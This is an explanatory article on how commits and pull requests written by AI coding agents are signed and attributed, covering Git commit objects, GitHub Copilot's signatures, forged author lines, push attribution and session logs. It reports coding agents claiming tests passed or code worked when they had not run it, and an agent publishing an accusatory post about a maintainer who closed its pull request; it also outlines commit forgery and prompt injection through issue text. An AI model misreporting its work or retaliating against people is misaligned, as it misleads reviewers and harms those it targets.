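# Signing and attributing commits and pull requests written by AI agents

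## What a commit records about who made it

AI coding agents are programs built on large language models that take a task in ordinary words, edit a software project's files, run commands such as its tests, and return a finished change. Many submit the change themselves, in the same place and form as a human programmer would. Reviewers and maintainers then want to know which changes came from an agent, which agent it was, and what instructions it was given. Toolmakers and software projects have developed several kinds of marks to show this. Some agents have their own accounts, some changes carry a cryptographic signature, and some carry a line of text that names the tool or links to a log of its work. Most of these marks are stored in the Git commit, a small data structure, or point to it from outside.

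### The commit object

Most software projects use Git to keep their history. A project's repository holds its files and a database of every earlier state that someone chose to record. Each recorded state is called a commit, and Git stores it as a short piece of text. The commit below is invented but follows the layout that Git's manual gives for a signed commit. Suppose that a programmer, Ana Ruiz, asked an agent on her laptop to fix a bug, and that the agent edited the files, wrote the commit message and ran the command to create the commit.

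```
tree 7b1f0c9e5d3a48626f1e0b7c9d8a35417e2c6f90
parent c04e91d72a6b8f35e1709c4db83f5a260d7e14b9
author Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1791190800 +0000
committer Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1791190800 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 U1NIU0lHAAAAAQAAADMAAAALc3NoLWVkMjU1MTkAAAAg
 (further lines of the signature)
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Fix rounding error in invoice totals

Sum the line items before rounding. All tests pass.

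Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
Agent-Session: sessions.example/7f3a
```

**Tree.** The long string is a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if a single character of the data changes. According to Git's documentation, Git hashes the content of each file, lists the names and hashes of a folder's files in a "tree", and then hashes that list. The top folder's hash therefore identifies the exact contents of every file.

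The **parent** is the hash of the previous commit. Each commit stores a whole snapshot, so Git works out the changes (the "diff" that reviewers read) by comparing that snapshot with the parent's.

**Author and committer.** The author is supposed to be whoever wrote the change, and the committer whoever recorded it. They can differ. For example, when someone edits a file on GitHub's website, the user is the author and GitHub is the committer. Each line has a name, an email address and a time in seconds since 1970. Git copies the name and address from the machine's settings, so both lines here name Ana even though she typed none of the fix.

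Git does not check the author or committer line. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma, Kancherla and colleagues, 2025) describes how a forger can exploit this. The forger copies a victim's email address from a public project's history, enters it in their own Git settings, and uploads a commit. GitHub matches commits to accounts by email address alone, so it displays the victim's profile as the author. In 2021 attackers uploaded malicious commits to PHP's source code under the names of its real developers. The same method works for impersonating agents. In safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a developer forges a commit in the name of GitHub's own coding agent. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) calls the two lines "just strings" and announces a separate record of the account that uploaded each commit.

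**Message and trailers.** The free-text message follows a blank line. The last two lines of the example are trailers, which are lines of the form `Key: value` at the end of the message. Git recognises trailers by their position and format. Any person or script can add one, and a project can set Git up to append them to every commit automatically. The best-known trailer for shared work, `Co-authored-by`, is a convention of the hosting services. Git itself has no built-in support for co-authors, as scivision's *Git trailer commit multiple authors* notes. According to GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization*, the committer types the line by hand, and the email address determines which account gets the credit. The co-author does not have to agree. GitHub has stricter rules for the `on-behalf-of` trailer, which credits an organisation: the commit must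 be signed, the committer must belong to the organisation, and both email addresses must be in a domain that the organisation has verified. The `Agent-Session` trailer in the example is made up and stands for any link to a log.

The commit's own name appears nowhere in its text, because Git computes the name from the text:

hash = SHA-1("commit " + length in bytes + null byte + text of the commit)

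The hash function is SHA-1, which produces a 40-character string like those on the tree and parent lines. *Git's hidden simplicity*, by the blogger allvpv, gives a few shell commands that anyone can use to recompute the hash and check that it matches. Since the commit's text includes the parent's hash, altering an old commit changes the hash of every commit after it. The hash therefore reveals changes to the content, but it doesn't show who made the commit, because a forged commit has a valid hash too.

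### From a laptop to a shared repository

A team keeps a shared copy of its repository on a hosting platform such as GitHub. A contributor, human or agent, makes commits on a branch (a separate line of history), uploads ("pushes") them, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge them into the main line. The pull request's page shows a description, the commits and the diff. Reviewers read it, comment and ask for changes, and someone with write permission merges it. The commits, or new ones that replace them, then join the history that everyone else builds on.

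### What a signature covers

A signature ties a commit to a key. Git passes the commit's full text, except the signature itself, to a program that signs it with a private key, and stores the result in the `gpgsig` field. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The signed text includes the tree and parent hashes, the author and committer lines, the message and the trailers. Because the hashes depend on every file and all earlier history, the signature covers those too. If someone later replaced one agent's name with another in a trailer, the check would fail.

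The signature doesn't show whether the co-author trailer was true when Ana signed it. She could sign the same trailer even if she had written the fix alone, or sign a commit that left the agent out. The signature also doesn't show whether she or the agent made the commit. If Git is set to sign every commit and Ana's key is unlocked, a commit that an agent creates on her laptop carries her signature. The signature covers the address of the session link but not the page at that address, which can change or disappear while the signature stays valid.

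Git works with several types of key:

- GPG keys, which users generate for themselves and which can expire or be open to revocation.
- SSH keys, the kind that programmers already use to log in to servers and to GitHub, and the simplest to set up.
- S/MIME certificates, which an organisation issues to its members.
- Short-lived certificates issued against a login. With Sigstore's *Gitsign*, the signer logs in through GitHub, Google or Microsoft and gets a certificate for that identity; the details of the signature go into a public log called Rekor, where others can check them later. Chainguard recommends this for automated workflows too, since the software can sign under an identity of its own and nobody has to store a long-lived secret for it.

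A valid signature shows that a certain key signed the commit, but someone still has to connect that key to a person or tool. The sample output in Git's manual reports a good signature, then warns that nothing indicates the signature belongs to the owner. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, GitHub checks GPG and SSH signatures against the public keys that users have added to their accounts, and S/MIME signatures against a list of trusted certificate authorities. If the check succeeds, the commit gets a "Verified" badge. For GPG and SSH signatures, the badge therefore means that a key registered to an account signed exactly this content.

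GitHub's "Verified" badge is weaker evidence of who wrote a commit than of who committed it. As Sharma and colleagues explain, a committer can enter another user as author, sign with their own key and still get "Verified". The label drops to "Partially verified" only if the named author has switched on vigilant mode. GitHub defines "Partially verified" as a signature that does not guarantee the author's consent. The badge is also permanent, because GitHub stores the result of the first successful check and does not repeat it. If a thief signs commits with a stolen key and GitHub verifies them before the owner revokes the key, those commits keep their badges.

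A missing badge is weak evidence of forgery, because most people do not sign their commits. Sharma and colleagues examined five years of commits in 60 popular repositories, excluding bots and edits made on GitHub's website, and found that about 10% were verified. The share was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine-learning ones. A commit with a valid signature can also lack the badge. According to an undated answer in Sigstore's *Gitsign FAQ*, GitHub labels Gitsign's commits "unverified" because it does not trust Sigstore's root certificate and its standard check treats a short-lived certificate as invalid once it has expired.

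### How merging discards signatures

Programmers can replace a commit but not edit it, because any change to its text changes its hash. Amending replaces the latest commit with a new one, even if only to correct a typo in the message. Rebasing recreates a series of commits on top of a different parent. In both cases, the old signature is not valid for the new commit, which stays unsigned until someone signs it.

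Replacement is routine at the moment of merging. GitHub offers three methods:

| Method | Original commits | Signatures on the main line |
|---|---|---|
| Merge commit | Kept, with one commit added to join them | The originals keep theirs |
| Rebase and merge | Replaced one by one, with new committer details and new hashes | None on the replacements |
| Squash and merge | Replaced by a single new commit | The originals' are gone; GitHub can sign the new commit itself |

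GitHub says it can't sign rebased commits as the committer because it has no access to their private key, or as itself because it did not truly create the commits. Developers who want signed commits can rebase on their own machines and push the result.

GitHub warns that squash merging loses the information about who authored the squashed commits and when they made each change. Trailers reach the main branch only if the new commit's message repeats them. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits that users make through its website, and safnet observes that this includes the final merge into the main branch. A "Verified" badge on that merge can therefore mean that somebody pressed GitHub's merge button, regardless of which keys signed the original commits.

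### Four questions to ask of any mark

The schemes for marking agent work differ a good deal in what they record, and it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Which account or key handled the change?
2. Which agent and which model wrote it?
3. Which session produced it, a session being one run of an agent on a task, from the first prompt to the last action?
4. What prompts and tool outputs did that session contain, unaltered?

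The signature on Ana's commit shows which key signed it. The co-author line names an agent but no model, and readers have to trust whoever wrote it. They also have to trust that the link points to the right session. Even then, the link doesn't guarantee the session's contents, because whoever runs the site could rewrite the log later. This kind of link is attribution, a statement about where the change came from. A binding would connect the change to the record in a way that lets readers detect whether either has been altered or swapped. For example, if the signed message included a hash of the log, a reader could at least tell whether the log had changed since the signing.

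The session and its contents matter most when an agent reports that its work is done and tested, as the message in the example does ("All tests pass"). Some false reports can be spotted without a log. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), Gong, Pinna and colleagues scored 23,247 agent pull requests for mismatches between description and code and found serious ones in 1.7%, though their score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. The most common mismatch was a description of changes that the agent had never made, which a reviewer can catch by reading the diff. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their edits.

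A claim about testing is harder to check, because a commit stores files but not the commands that were run. Reviewers can rerun the tests, but that only helps if the tests exercise the right thing. In one case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent rebuilt a plugin, passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds and told the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The test had used a mock client and never contacted the real services. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their recorded actions and found nine reports that the record contradicted, all of which claimed the work was complete. Six of the nine concerned newly built agents, and in four of those the builder vouched for code it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that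 its finished program gave the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Such reports may well be uncommon. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the fourteen agent set-ups never took a shortcut and then called the job done in any of their twelve runs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps examined. That figure comes from the agents' logged tool calls, and a reviewer could not have worked it out from the commits alone.

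## GitHub Copilot's bot account, its signature and the authenticated pusher

GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, runs on GitHub's servers. A user assigns it an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) or mentions `@copilot` on a pull request. The agent works in the background and submits its commits on a branch. Because GitHub runs both the agent and the platform that hosts the code, GitHub can check things about Copilot's commits that Git alone cannot.

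### Copilot as author, the requester as co-author

When Ana Ruiz's agent fixed the invoice bug on her laptop, Git recorded Ana as the author and the agent appeared only in a trailer. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), which uses the agent's earlier name, Copilot is instead the author of every commit it makes, and a trailer names the person who gave it the task as co-author. Another trailer links to the session log.

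Naming the agent as author makes its work easy to find, because anyone can list a repository's commits by author. Naming the requester as co-author gives reviewers someone to ask. GitHub lets only users with write access to a repository start the agent there, so the requester has logged in and is someone the project trusts with its code. A `Co-authored-by` line that a person types by hand looks the same in the commit but doesn't show either of these things. The author line does not identify the model, because "Copilot" is a product name.

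### Why unsigned commits shut the agent out

Until April 2026, Copilot did not sign its commits. Some organisations refuse unsigned commits on their important branches. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Signed Commits Enforcement* sets out such a policy for its staff, and the automation project Ansible recently adopted one for its main GitHub organisation. Ansible's *IMPORTANT* includes commands contributors can use to re-sign work they have already submitted.

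When a repository requires signed commits, a human contributor can create a key and sign, but Copilot's users had no way to make the agent sign. In June 2025 the developer behind safnet had to switch off the signing rule to accept a pull request from Copilot. The developer found no setting that would exempt only Copilot, and chose to give up the rule to use the agent because code review and automated security tests still protected the project. The gap was odd because GitHub's other bots had signed for years. Hutchings (2019) had announced that all bots would sign by default, and gave the example of Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies.

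GitHub's first remedy, in November 2025, was to let administrators exempt Copilot from chosen rules while keeping them for code that people push. *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) explains that GitHub had until then automatically disabled the agent in any repository with a rule it could not meet. An exemption let the agent work there, but its commits were still unsigned, so the project gave up the signature check for a contributor it could not question.

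On 3 April 2026 GitHub removed the need for the exemption. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, the agent now signs every commit, its commits appear as "Verified", and it works in repositories that require signatures.

Other cloud agents can run into the same rule. In *Codex Web creates empty branches in repositories with required signed commits*, one user of OpenAI's cloud agent reports that it created a branch on GitHub but never published its commit there. The user had been able to create signed commits inside the agent's environment, and so suspected that the problem was in how the product delivered them.

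### The forged Copilot commit

The safnet post also describes the forgery mentioned earlier. Its author gave Copilot a real task in the repository, downloaded the result, and read the name and email address on Copilot's commit. The author then put those details on a new commit and opened a pull request with it. GitHub displayed the commit as Copilot's.

safnet points to the missing "Verified" badge as the giveaway. In June 2025 it gave nothing away, because Copilot's real commits had no badge either. A reviewer who knew this could not use the badge to tell the two apart. The missing badge became useful evidence only when GitHub started signing all of Copilot's work. A commit from after 3 April 2026 that names Copilot as author and has no signature is now suspect, unless a rebase has removed the signature. Older commits remain ambiguous.

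A more careful forger could name Copilot as the author, keep their own name as committer, and sign the commit. GitHub would label it "Verified" because the badge applies to the committer, not the author. Vigilant mode on Copilot's account would lower the label, but GitHub does not say whether it has switched this on. A reviewer has to check whose key signed the commit, not just whether a badge appears beside Copilot's name.

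### What Copilot's signature proves

GitHub says the signature shows that Copilot made the commit and that nobody has altered it since. Any valid signature supports the claim that the commit is unaltered, but whether Copilot made it depends on who can use the signing key. GitHub does not name the key's holder in its announcement or in its explanation of commit signatures.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own cloud agents, gives more detail. According to Cursor's *Security & Network*, a hardware security module holds the agents' signing key. This device signs on request without releasing the key, so a misbehaving agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. Cursor says the badge lets a team confirm that a commit came from Cursor. The badge identifies Cursor's service, and a trailer names the customer who started the work.

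According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can edit files and run programs, but it cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly. GitHub limits it to "simple push operations" on a single branch, either the branch of the pull request where a user called it or a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`. Copilot has to pass its changes to other software that GitHub controls, whereas an agent with command-line access on an ordinary computer could change the author's name in Git's settings, commit, sign and push.

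If an attacker hides instructions in the text of an issue and Copilot follows them, the attacker may get bad code into the commit. GitHub filters out hidden characters, but may not catch everything. The restriction makes it much harder to get the commit signed under another name or pushed straight to the main branch. The signature is best read as a statement by GitHub's service that the files came out of a Copilot session, and it is not evidence that the agent did what its user wanted.

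Under GitHub's general rules for bots, GitHub verifies a bot's signature only if the request to create the commit comes from the authenticated bot and includes no custom author, committer or signature details. A bot therefore can't use this route to get a verified commit in someone else's name. GitHub does not state whether Copilot's commits are created this way. If they are, GitHub fills in the author line rather than the agent.

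One company, GitHub, runs the agent, makes or receives its commits, checks the signatures and displays the badge. A reader who trusts GitHub can therefore use the badge to rule out a third party posing as Copilot, but the badge is much weaker evidence against a fault or break-in at GitHub itself.

The signature also doesn't show who wrote the code. A user could paste a finished function into a request and tell Copilot to add it unchanged, and the commit would name Copilot as the author. Users can also push their own commits to Copilot's branch, so a pull request that Copilot opened may contain work by several authors. Signatures apply to individual commits, so reviewers have to check each one.

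According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, in repositories that require signed commits, only a pull request's author can squash and merge it on the website. Copilot is the author of its pull requests but cannot merge them, so a person who wants a single commit has to squash the work locally and sign the result with their own key. An ordinary merge commit keeps Copilot's signatures.

### Agents that use a developer's login and key

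Many agents run on a developer's machine and use whatever access is already there. Cursor offers both agents that it hosts and agents that customers run on their own machines, and an answer on its support forum, *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted*, explains the difference. When Cursor hosts the agent, the agent pushes with a token that belongs to Cursor's GitHub app, and the commit's author is "Cursor Agent". When a customer hosts the agent, the agent pushes with any credentials it finds on the machine and takes the author's name from the machine's Git settings. Cursor designed it this way so that customers keep control of their credentials.

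An agent on Ana's laptop commits with Ana's credentials. Her login, address and key all match, so the commit gets its badge even if she never opened the files. Before agents could use the command line, it was fairly safe to assume that the key's owner had at least seen the change. Copilot's commits name an agent on the author line, so reviewers know not to assume this.

The remedy is to give the agent its own identity. The forum answer lists several options: a key for a single repository, a machine account created by the company, or a GitHub app's token. Each keeps the agent's pushes separate from Ana's but hides who set the task, unless the commit message includes it. The customer who asked the question wanted the agent to push as whichever colleague started the session, which Cursor does not offer for self-hosted agents.

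A co-author trailer can fill the gap, but the same answer describes how it can credit the wrong person. On Cursor's hosted agents, a script adds the user who started the session as co-author. Sometimes the model has already written a `Co-authored-by` line that it copied from an older commit. The script leaves the existing trailer alone, so the commit credits someone who had nothing to do with it. Cursor signs every commit from its hosted agents, so a commit can have a valid signature and still name the wrong co-author.

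GitHub has also begun to let agents call a model without a personal login. In a preview introduced on 27 October, an agent that a company builds on Copilot's software can make requests under the company's own app, using a short-lived token (GitHub, 2026). GitHub bills the organisation and records which app used the service. The change applies only to model requests and does not determine whose name goes on the commits that follow.

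### The authenticated pusher

GitHub requires a login to push, so it has always known who uploads a commit, but until recently it did not attach this information to each commit. On 12 October 2026 it announced push attribution, a lasting record of the account that pushed each commit. GitHub displays this record beside the author and committer and makes it available to other software. The feature is in a limited preview, which only customers on GitHub's Enterprise plan can request to join.

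It comes with a rule, `Committer must match pusher`, that administrators can switch on. GitHub compares the email address on the committer line with the pusher's verified addresses and rejects the push if none matches. Suppose that a thief steals the login of Ben, a junior colleague of Ana's, and pushes a commit with Ana's name and address on the author and committer lines, hoping that reviewers will approve it. The rule, which GitHub designed for this case, blocks the push because Ana's address is not one of Ben's.

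Phabricator, an older code review platform, gained a similar check in 2014. *Add "pusher is committer" to Herald as a pre-commit rule* (epriestley, 2014) added it so that administrators could require committers to be authentic.

The rule covers one line of the commit and one kind of mismatch. As GitHub describes it, the outcomes would be these:

| What the commit claims | Does the rule block it? | Does the recorded pusher expose it? |
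|---|---|---|
| Another person's address on the committer line | Yes | The push fails |
| Copilot on the author line, the forger's own address on the committer line | No | Yes, to anyone who looks |
| A co-author who had no part in the work | No | No |
| The victim's name on both lines, pushed with the victim's stolen login | No | No |
| Ana's name on both lines, pushed by her agent with her login | No | No |

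The second row may well describe the safnet forgery. The developer behind it describes faking the commit's author. If the committer line still held the developer's real address, the new rule would have let the commit through, but that line would have named someone other than Copilot, and the recorded pusher would have confirmed it.

The last row is probably the most common case in the table, and it involves no forgery. The login is Ana's, but GitHub can't detect whether a person or a program on her laptop used it, so it records "Ana" either way.

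The rule could discourage honest labelling. If Ana's company puts its agent's name and address on the author and committer lines but the agent still pushes with Ana's login, GitHub rejects the push because the committer address isn't Ana's. The company can give the agent its own account, which is the better solution, or put Ana's address back on the committer line, which is quicker but removes the agent from that line. The rule would also hinder someone who pushes a colleague's unaltered commits.

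### Who answers for an agent's pull request

Many teams require at least one approval before anyone can merge a pull request, so that two people look at each change. An agent with its own account could defeat that purpose. Ana could ask Copilot for a change, approve the result as if it were a colleague's, and merge it without anyone else looking at it.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but their approval does not count toward the number that the repository requires, so somebody else has to approve it. This safeguard applies only where a team requires approvals. Elsewhere, GitHub still wants a human to review and merge Copilot's pull request, but that human can be the one who asked for it.

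If the agent on Ana's laptop had made the same change, the pull request would have been hers, and the ordinary rule that people can't approve their own pull requests would have had the same effect. But the reviewer wouldn't have known that an agent wrote the change.

Automations are standing instructions that start Copilot on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new issue. Nobody requests the individual change, so GitHub attributes the pull request to the user who created the automation, and that user cannot approve it. That user may have written the instructions months earlier and not thought about them since. If an event triggers the run, part of the prompt may come from whoever caused the event. By default, GitHub ignores events from users without write access, but a project can choose to accept them. Someone without write access can then influence a change that GitHub attributes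 to the automation's creator.

When a project publishes a new version, GitHub can generate a list of the pull requests that went into it. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* describes a June 2026 update to this list. Entries that used to end "by @copilot" now name the developer first, as in "by @monalisa with @copilot". GitHub says it did this to give developers recognition. Users of the software can also see from the entry whom to ask about a change. The credit survives a squash merge because GitHub builds the list from pull requests, not commit messages.

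Two later changes have made the second reviewer less certain to be human. Copilot code review is a separate function that reads pull requests and comments on them. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended its automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Since 1 September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to count its approvals toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Copilot's approval, like a human reviewer's, lapses if someone pushes new commits.

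GitHub's announcement does not say whether Copilot's review can approve Copilot's own work. If it can, Copilot could supply both the change and the approval in a repository that requires one approval, and the requester would only have to merge. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) describes Agent Merge, a function elsewhere in the product line that completes the merge once a pull request has met its conditions, if the developer has allowed that step. A team that relies on approvals to guarantee that a person has read the change should check these settings, because an approval count does not show whether the approver was a person.

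### An agent account with an unknown operator

Only people with write access to a repository can ask Copilot to work on it, so GitHub can always identify the requester. Most open-source projects also accept pull requests from strangers, who copy the repository to their own account (a "fork"), make commits there and propose them to the original project. Strangers have every permission in their own forks, and an agent with its own account can also fork a repository and propose commits.

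In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 at matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. As Willison (2026) recounts, the pull request offered a small speed improvement in response to an issue labelled for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The project requires a human to take part in new code contributions and had reserved the issue for newcomers who wanted to learn. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

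The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a program for agents that act with little supervision. According to Mossdorf's *WTF*, Shambaugh cited the agent's own website when he explained why he had closed the pull request. GitHub had not checked the information he relied on. Nobody at matplotlib knew who had set the agent up. A few days later, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account was still active and that no one had claimed it. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* lists the deployer as unknown.

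The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did. The agent had instructions to find projects, fork them, commit and open pull requests through GitHub's command-line tool. The operator said they mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and denied ordering the blog post or reading it before it appeared.

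Shambaugh could not confirm any of this, partly because outsiders had no log of the agent's activity beyond its public actions on GitHub. The operator could have invented the description of the prompts. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the post on its own, 20% that the operator had directed it, and 5% that there was no agent and a human had done it all.

Push attribution would not have helped Shambaugh. The agent had its own login, so the recorded pusher would have been crabby-rathbun. If the committer line carried the account's verified address, the commit would have satisfied `Committer must match pusher`. The operator could also have added a signing key to the account so that every commit showed a "Verified" badge. These checks would have confirmed that the work came from crabby-rathbun, which Shambaugh could already see.

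The account name let Shambaugh connect the pull request with the comments that followed, and a project can block an account that causes trouble. He asked GitHub not to delete this one so that a public record would remain. But he could not learn from the account whom to hold responsible, or what instructions the agent had been following when it turned on him.

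## GitHub Copilot's link from a commit to its session log

Shambaugh could read everything MJ Rathbun posted publicly but none of the instructions behind it. Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's platform, which keeps a log of each session. Since 20 March 2026, the agent's commits have included an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer linking to that log. GitHub describes it as a "permanent link" to "the full session logs", meant to help reviewers find out why Copilot made a change and auditors trace the change later.

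If Ana gave the invoice bug to Copilot instead of the agent on her laptop, the commit message might look like this:

```
Fix rounding error in invoice totals

Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log on GitHub)
Co-authored-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
```

A forger could copy the trailer from a real Copilot commit into their own commit, and the link would open a genuine log of unrelated work. Readers can guard against this by checking that the commit also has Copilot's signature, which covers the trailer. However, GitHub's announcement doesn't say whether GitHub's software adds the trailer or the model writes it with the rest of the message. Software would be safer, because models in Cursor's agents have copied co-author lines from older commits.

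A squash merge can drop the trailer, but a reader can still print the session log by entering the pull request number in GitHub's command-line tool.

### What the log contains

According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, the log shows Copilot's "internal reasoning" and the tools it used to understand the repository, make changes and validate its work. Copilot works in a temporary environment where it can run tests and linters (programs that check code for common mistakes) before pushing. Once that environment is gone, the log may be the only convenient record of what ran there.

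The session log includes the setup that runs before Copilot starts the task. Copilot copies the repository and starts a firewall if the project uses one, and GitHub records when each step starts and finishes. The log also shows the output of any setup steps the project adds, such as installing the libraries its tests need. This output helps when a test passes for Copilot but fails for the reviewer, because the two environments may have had different libraries installed.

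Copilot can also delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that reports back to it. It often does this to research the code before making changes. GitHub collapses the subagent's activity in the session log by default, so readers have to expand it to see the full output.

The reasoning in the log, which the model wrote as it worked, can suggest why Copilot chose one fix over another. But it is the model's own account, and GitHub does not say whether the log shows all of it. The tool calls are better evidence of what happened, because the model can write "I will run the tests" without running them, while a logged test command with its result shows that they ran.

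It is less clear whether the session log stores the whole output of every tool. The word "full" in GitHub's announcement suggests that it does, but the guide mentions only prompts, responses and file changes, not command output, when it describes what people can see in a shared session. GitHub also keeps separate "verbose logs" in GitHub Actions, the service that powers Copilot's environment, so the session log is evidently not the most detailed record. If a test run prints thousands of lines, a reviewer can't be sure that the session log has them all.

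GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026) describes a tool that loads the session logs for a pull request into Copilot Chat, so reviewers who don't want to read them can ask what changed, what Copilot validated and why. This could save a lot of time on a long session. The answer is a model's summary of another model's work, so anyone relying on it for an important change should check it against the relevant log entry.

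### Who can open the log, and for how long

GitHub shares cloud sessions by default with everyone who has access to the repository, so a reviewer who can see the code should be able to open the log. In a public repository, strangers can presumably open it too, so developers should be careful about what they put in a prompt.

Cloning a repository copies its whole history, including the trailers that link to session logs, but not the logs themselves. If a company gives a customer a clone of its repository but no access to the repository on GitHub, the customer receives links to logs it can't open.

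Users can archive a cloud session, which removes it from their list, but they cannot delete it. This matters in an audit because the person who asked for a bad change can't erase the prompt that led to it.

*Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, a post by Microsoft employee jorgebalderas (2025), says that Copilot coding agent's session logs stay "for the life of the account" for organisations on the Business and Enterprise plans. At that time, GitHub kept prompts and suggestions from other uses of Copilot for 28 days, except those from chat and code completion in an editor, which it did not keep.

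The post does not specify whose account it means. If it means the developer's, the log behind a change could disappear when the developer leaves and the account closes, even though the code is still in use. The log would outlast any one employee if the post means the organisation's account. The post predates the trailer by four months. GitHub's later phrase, "permanent link", is consistent with the post but leaves unclear what happens to the log if someone deletes the repository.

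### Sessions on a developer's own machine

Copilot also runs in a terminal, in code editors and in a desktop app. GitHub calls these local sessions, and its rules for them are very different:

| | Cloud agent session | Local session |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it by default | Anyone with access to the repository | Only the user |
| Whether the user can delete it | No, only archive it | Yes |
| Where the record is | GitHub | The user's machine, plus a copy on GitHub if syncing is on |

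GitHub describes `Agent-Logs-Url` only for the cloud agent. For local sessions, VS Code (Microsoft's code editor) keeps a history on the user's machine that includes the hashes of commits that came up during each session. This helps developers find their own past work, but a reviewer who starts from the commit has no link to the session unless the developer shares it.

Local records also vary in how much they hold. Copilot's command-line tool saves what GitHub calls a complete record of each session as files on the user's machine, and puts a subset into a database for searching. VS Code's database kept up to 1,000 characters of each user message and 5,000 of each response, according to its guide *Query session history with chronicle*. A developer who pasted a long specification into a prompt could lose most of it from this history. The newer guide, *Save, sync, and query session history*,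 no longer gives these limits, and explains how to copy an entire conversation, including tool calls and thinking steps, or export the prompts and responses as a file.

The command-line tool uploads sessions to the user's GitHub account by default, although a company on a Business or Enterprise plan has to allow this first. VS Code now leaves syncing off until the user turns it on. VS Code tries to remove passwords and other secrets before uploading, so the copy on GitHub can legitimately differ from the local one.

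A user can also edit the session files on their own machine. If the search database is lost or damaged, the command-line tool can rebuild it from those files and sync the data to GitHub. GitHub mentions no check for edits to the files, so in principle a developer could rewrite a prompt, rebuild the database and share the result. A shared local session is best treated as something the developer supplied, like a description of the work, whereas a cloud session's log reaches the reader without the developer handling it first.

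### A signed address and an unsigned log

Copilot's signature covers the log's address in the commit trailer but not the log itself, which is on GitHub's servers. If a fault deleted half of the log, or someone with access to the servers removed a failed test from it, the commit would keep its valid signature and "Verified" badge. A reader who opened the link could not tell from the commit that the log had changed.

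A hash of the log in the signed commit message would reveal a later change to the log, but GitHub's announcement of the trailer and its guide to agent sessions mention neither a hash nor a signature for the log. Based on these documents, Copilot's trailer attributes the commit to a specific session, which is much more precise than naming the product, but it does not bind the commit to the log's contents.

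GitHub would also have to decide how much of the log to hash. A session can continue after a commit, so the finished log may contain entries that did not exist when Copilot signed. The hash could cover only the log up to that point. Some tools for signed session records include a hash of the log in the record.

Even a hash would protect the log only after GitHub computed it. GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026) explains that the agent's environment streams its logs to GitHub over the same connection it uses to call the model. Some companies run that environment on their own machines. The test output then originates on hardware the company controls, so an outsider has to trust the company as well as GitHub.

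GitHub has little obvious reason to falsify a customer's log, and ordinary faults such as missing output are probably a bigger risk than tampering. Relying on GitHub is a more serious problem in a dispute over Copilot itself. If a customer claims that the agent ignored an instruction and damaged a project, the company that supplied the agent also holds the main record of the customer's instructions.

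Readers can check part of the log themselves. If the logged edits add up to exactly the commit's diff, the log almost certainly belongs to that change. Readers can also rerun a logged test, but they cannot reconstruct a prompt from the code, because many different prompts could have produced it.

### When the last test came before the last edit

This example session is invented, but Copilot supports each step. Ana asks Copilot to fix a rounding error. While the tests are running, she realises that credit notes have the same problem and sends a second message. GitHub calls this "steering". It lets a user redirect Copilot without stopping the session, and Copilot acts on the message after it finishes its current tool call.

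| Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Ana asks Copilot to fix rounding in invoice totals |
| 14:03 | Copilot edits `invoice.py` |
| 14:04 | Copilot starts the full test suite |
| 14:05 | Ana writes, "Do the same for credit notes" |
| 14:06 | The test run ends with 212 tests passed |
| 14:07 | Copilot edits `credit_note.py` |
| 14:08 | Copilot commits both files and pushes |
| 14:09 | Copilot writes "All tests pass" in the pull request |

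A reviewer can see from the log that Copilot ran the test suite once, all 212 tests passed, and Copilot then changed another file. The statement in the pull request was true of the files at 14:06, but Copilot had no test results for the version it submitted.

The last edit may be correct, or it may have broken something that worked at 14:06. The log doesn't show which, because it contains no run of the final version. To find out, the reviewer has to run the tests on the exact commit that Copilot pushed, or have the project's automated checks do so. If the tests pass, the statement "All tests pass" is true, even though Copilot hadn't checked. *AgentSWE* describes a real case of this, in which GPT-5.6 Sol never ran the final file.

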